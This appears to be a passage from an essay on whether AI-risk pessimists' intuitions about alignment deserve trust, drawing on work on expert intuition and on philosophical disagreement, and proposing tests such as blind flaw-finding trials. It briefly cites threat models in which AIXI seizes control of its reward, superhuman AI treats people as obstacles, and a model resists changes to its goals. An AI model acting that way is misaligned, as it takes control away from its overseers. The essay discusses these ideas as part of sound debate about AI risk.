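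The scientists were not always open, either. Some answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask would not learn what mattered. Yudkowsky has likewise held back his ideas about what AI systems lack, for what he considers good reasons. In both cases, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the missing knowledge is tacit rather than deliberately withheld.

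Most tests are less clear than whether a laser fires. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, point out that scientists need tacit knowledge even to agree on whether somebody has successfully repeated an experiment. If a repetition fails, the original experimenters can say that the others lacked the skill, and critics dislike the same reply from the pessimists. But that reply need not end the argument. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and found that this prompts researchers to think about what counts as the same experiment and what part skill and experience play in it.

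### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have a more general answer to the question of whom to believe. Gary Klein had spent much of his career admiring the intuitions of experts such as fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing that intuitions go wrong. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, and mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), conclude that a skilled intuition is the recognition of a pattern stored in memory. It can develop only under two conditions:

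- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, even if the expert cannot say what they are.
- The expert has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but when researchers asked how, they could not say. The researchers then went through particular cases with them in detail and found a range of cues. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training programme. So the nurses really could not explain their judgements at first, but they could when someone who knew how to question them helped.

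Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from highly educated experts over many years and found that the experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the subject more than the experts, since large historical developments are too complex to predict far ahead.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

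An expert's confidence is little help in judging whether their intuition is reliable. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he had a powerful sense of knowing how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Yudkowsky's experience of immediately seeing gaping holes in a plan may likewise be exactly the same whether or not the holes are there.

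### Both conditions applied to superhuman AI

A person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid bills but poor at spotting signs of fraud. The pessimists' conclusion combines several kinds of judgement, which do not all meet the conditions equally well.

Finding a flaw in a particular proposal can meet both conditions. If the proposal is mathematical, anyone can check it for flaws, and a critic can quickly learn whether he was right, as Hay could when he noticed that AIXI would seize control of its reward. A person who did this for twenty years could well develop an intuition worth trusting.

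People can also learn from feedback how a training method will affect present-day AI. But most of that feedback goes to the people who train the models, and MIRI's early work was largely mathematical.

Whether humanity will solve alignment in time depends on what companies, governments and researchers do over many years. Judging that is much more like making one of Tetlock's forecasts, and nobody should expect to have a trained intuition for it.

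A superhuman AI's behaviour may be quite regular. The pessimists think it would be, because in their view any strong enough search treats people as obstacles. But nobody has had the chance to learn these regularities from experience. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters are skilled and the building obeys the laws of physics, but they have never seen a fire like this one, so their sense of how long the building will stand may be badly wrong.

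A pessimist can reply that he isn't relying on pattern recognition. He expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity for the same reason he expects a beginner to lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess, which he can predict without having seen the two play. The reply is reasonable, but it replaces the appeal to skill with an argument that people without the skill can examine. They can ask, for instance, whether humanity would have to compete with the AI at all.

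Harms and Soares both appeal to MIRI's years of failed attempts to solve the problem. Those attempts gave real feedback about the approaches MIRI tried, but they are less informative about approaches that other people favour. There is also a risk of something like the doctor's mistake. If a respected critic rejects a plan and its author drops it, nobody learns whether it would have worked, but the critic remembers it as another failure.

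Optimists' intuitions are no better on the most important question, whether a superhuman system could be controlled. An engineer who has trained hundreds of language models has had a great deal of feedback, but all of it came from systems that could not have overpowered her. Whether a superhuman system would resemble them is disputed, so her feeling that it would be easy to control deserves no more trust than the pessimist's feeling that it would not. If both gave up the confidence that comes from intuition alone, whoever had claimed to be nearly certain would have to give up the most.

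### Insight that one philosopher cannot give another

The pessimist might answer that he can see the truth even though he cannot prove to anyone that he sees it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen took this possibility seriously in his 1996 essay *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* He believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, perfectly understood every argument he could give for this and still rejected the conclusion. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight Lewis lacked, which had to be incommunicable because he had done all he could to communicate it.

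He was unsure of this guess. He was confident only that there must be some good answer, because otherwise nobody could be justified in holding any philosophical view that equally able people reject. He thought political beliefs were in the same position. Whether capital punishment deters murder is a question of fact, yet intelligent people who know all the evidence still argue about it. The dispute about AI resembles this one at least as much as it resembles the dispute about free will.

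In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, the economist Robin Hanson called the stance a clear case of bias and said that people in van Inwagen's position should at least be much less certain. One of his readers added that, as far as anyone else could judge, van Inwagen and Lewis were in perfectly symmetrical positions. Lewis could just as well have supposed that he had an insight van Inwagen lacked. If both may reason like this, each will keep his opinion whether or not it is true, and an outsider learns nothing from either of them keeping it.

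Van Inwagen's essay attacked a double standard: he thought many philosophers demanded more evidence for religious beliefs than for their own views on philosophy and politics. He asked how philosophers who claimed an incommunicable insight could be sure that religious believers did not have one too. By the same reasoning, a pessimist about AI who claims such an insight must let optimists claim one as well.

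The post *Reasonable Disagreement* tries to argue on van Inwagen's behalf that some of philosophers' beliefs must be impossible to communicate, because philosophers disagree about important questions and nothing they can tell one another is enough to explain why. But a mistake that nobody has found yet could also explain the disagreement.

In the blog discussion of this question, Yudkowsky sided with Hanson. He accepted that philosophers disagree but asked what justified calling their disagreement reasonable. He said that feeling reasonable was not enough, because most known errors of reasoning feel reasonable too. That would make it awkward for him to rely on van Inwagen's defence, and he mostly doesn't. Van Inwagen regarded Lewis as at least his equal, whereas Yudkowsky told Englander that the optimists see less clearly. This is consistent with what he said on the blog, but it is a claim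 about other people's abilities, and it needs evidence that van Inwagen's modest guess did not.

Sometimes a person is right to hold out against nearly everyone. In the *Monty Hall* puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door, which he knows does not hide the prize, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from one third to two thirds, because the first choice is wrong two times in three and switching then always wins. Most people who hear the puzzle for the first time insist that switching makes no difference, but someone who understands it needn't become less sure each time another person disagrees. Her insight is hard to convey, but she can easily test it by playing 300 rounds with a doubter, who will see her win about 200 of them by switching.

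People who disagree can also tell each other how reliable their convictions are, even if they cannot convey what is behind them. Van Inwagen could have asked how often his own feelings of this kind, and Lewis's, had turned out to be right. Philosophers seldom find out whether they were right, which is one reason they can disagree for so long.

### Intuitions on the optimists' side

Optimists also have intuitions they cannot fully explain. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah said it seemed "non-trivially probable" that partial safeguards would hold for long enough, and he traced this partly to an intuition that fairly narrow AI could improve on human alignment research. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith described the feeling that an image classifier is not the type of system anyone needs to worry about, and he thought the same might turn out to be true of many more systems than he expected.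 He also gave some probability to the idea that treating advanced AI as a rational maximiser is "misguided somehow".

An appeal to "somehow" is no more checkable than a feeling that a plan is doomed, so a critic who objects to the pessimists' wordless knowledge should object to this as well. However, Shah and Carlsmith used their intuitions to justify being unsure. A vague suspicion that one has misunderstood something is a fair reason to avoid extreme probabilities, because there are many ways to be wrong and nobody can list them all. Justifying a probability close to one takes much more than a vague conviction. An optimist who was 99 per cent sure of a good outcome but could not say why would be open to the same objection as the pessimist.

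### What a failed explanation is worth

Some invented figures show how much an observer should make of it when a pessimist explains himself at length and the listener remains unconvinced. Suppose the observer starts by giving a 10 per cent probability to the idea that the pessimist has a real insight. This is not the probability of doom, which could be high or low either way. Suppose also that a careful listener would remain unconvinced 70 per cent of the time if the insight were real, since it is hard to convey, and 95 per cent of the time if it were not. After one failed explanation, the probability that the insight is real should be

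(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.07 / 0.925 ≈ 0.076

or about 7.6 per cent. The failure counts against the pessimist, but only a little. He is entitled to say that one stubborn listener proves very little.

Now suppose that a real insight of this kind could never be conveyed, so that a listener would be certain to remain unconvinced. The calculation becomes

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.1 / 0.955 ≈ 0.105

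and the probability rises to about 10.5 per cent. This is as much as a failed explanation can ever do for the pessimist on these figures, and it is almost nothing. The reason is that people without an insight fail to convince careful listeners nearly all the time too. It would take 43 such failures in a row, with independent listeners, to bring the observer from 10 per cent to even odds.

The assumption that a real insight can never be conveyed is generous to the pessimist, but it is also dangerous for him. If it were true, even one person who had truly acquired his insight from him would show that the insight was not real. Pessimists do persuade people, and Mowshowitz says he learned some of the skill from Yudkowsky, so pessimists have good reason to prefer the first set of figures.

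On those figures, success in convincing a listener is far more informative than failure. The chance of convincing a careful listener is 30 per cent if the insight is real and 5 per cent if it is not, so one success should raise the probability that it is real from 10 to 40 per cent. But this result depends heavily on how easily people accept a false idea. If an eloquent pessimist with no insight could still convince 25 per cent of careful listeners, one success would raise the probability only to about 12 per cent. Counting converts is therefore a poor test, and an observer would learn more from evidence that eloquence cannot produce.

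### Checks for people without the skill

People can recognise a rare insight as valid even if they did not have it themselves. The strongest chess players, such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, noticed patterns that other grandmasters missed, but according to Kahneman and Klein the others could see that the insight was valid once somebody explained it. The same is true of a well-known creativity test that asks for one word that goes with each of three others. Few people quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everybody can see that "sky" is right.

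An outsider who still cannot see the pattern can use several kinds of check. The pessimists and their critics have tried some of these informally, but apparently none under controlled conditions.

Recorded forecasts have had the most attention, thanks to Ngo. Yudkowsky's record so far is mixed and mostly about matters other than the central claim. Forecasts would be more useful if both sides recorded them before the same experiments, such as a test of whether a model trained in a certain way will resist a change to its goals.

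*Independent agreement* would show that the skill responds to something outside the person who has it. Somebody could send ten new alignment proposals to several people who are supposed to have the skill, forbid them to confer, and see whether they name the same fatal flaw in each. Existing agreement is hard to interpret, because much of the field has read Yudkowsky and Soares worked with him for years. Even independent agreement would not be enough, since members of a profession can share a mistake. But disagreement about where the flaws were would count against the defence.

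The organiser could also send the same proposal to one person twice, some months apart and in different words. Experts are often less consistent than they think. In one study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, a researcher worked out a simple formula that imitated their judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same rule every time. The same method might reveal part of what a pessimist cannot put into words. If a short rule, such as rejecting every plan that relies on people rating an AI's answers, predicted most of his verdicts, he would have a premise to defend.

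The defence would be more persuasive if people who learned the skill came to share the pessimists' view of AI, especially if they began as sceptics. So far the evidence is mostly personal accounts, such as Mowshowitz's. Courses in computer security have taught a related skill but never tested it on AI. Anyone running a course that did so would have to define success beforehand. If teachers say that a student has learned the skill only when she becomes a pessimist, every graduate will agree with them, and that agreement won't be evidence for their view. She should pass by finding flaws, and it would then be interesting to see what she believed about AI.

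An interviewer could make the teaching easier by questioning Yudkowsky the way the researchers questioned the nurses. The researchers asked what had happened with one baby at a time, rather than asking for a theory of infection. The long conversations of 2021 were mostly arguments, and nobody took Yudkowsky through fifty rejected plans to find out what he noticed first in each.

Blind trials are the most direct test of the supposed skill. The organisers would collect proposals, hide a serious flaw in some of them and leave the others sound. People with and without the skill would then look for the flaws, without knowing how many there were. The test must include sound proposals because a critic who condemns everything will never miss a flaw, and Yudkowsky thinks that every existing plan for surviving superhuman AI fails.

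For the same reason, participants should have to say where the flaw is. Suppose ten of the proposals are flawed, and each of these has ten steps, one of which contains the flaw. Someone guessing would find about one of the ten flaws on average, and would find seven or more only about once in 110,000 attempts. A pessimist who found eight, when experienced AI engineers found three, would have shown a skill at finding flaws that eloquence alone could not produce.

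The organisers could make the comparison fairer by using a *premortem*, an exercise that Kahneman and Klein describe. The people working on a project imagine that it has already ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they are told that failure is certain. Pessimists already believe that the plans will fail, so they may find more flaws just because they look harder. If the engineers did as well as the pessimists after a premortem, the difference between them would be a habit that anybody could learn in an afternoon.

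The hardest part would be choosing the proposals. Nobody knows of a plan for superhuman AI that is certainly sound, so the organisers would have to use smaller problems with known answers, such as security protocols or reward schemes for simulated robots. If a pessimist did well, he would have shown skill at those problems, but a critic could still say that superhuman AI is different. If he did badly, he could hardly complain about the choice of problems, because he claims to see the same thing in all of them.
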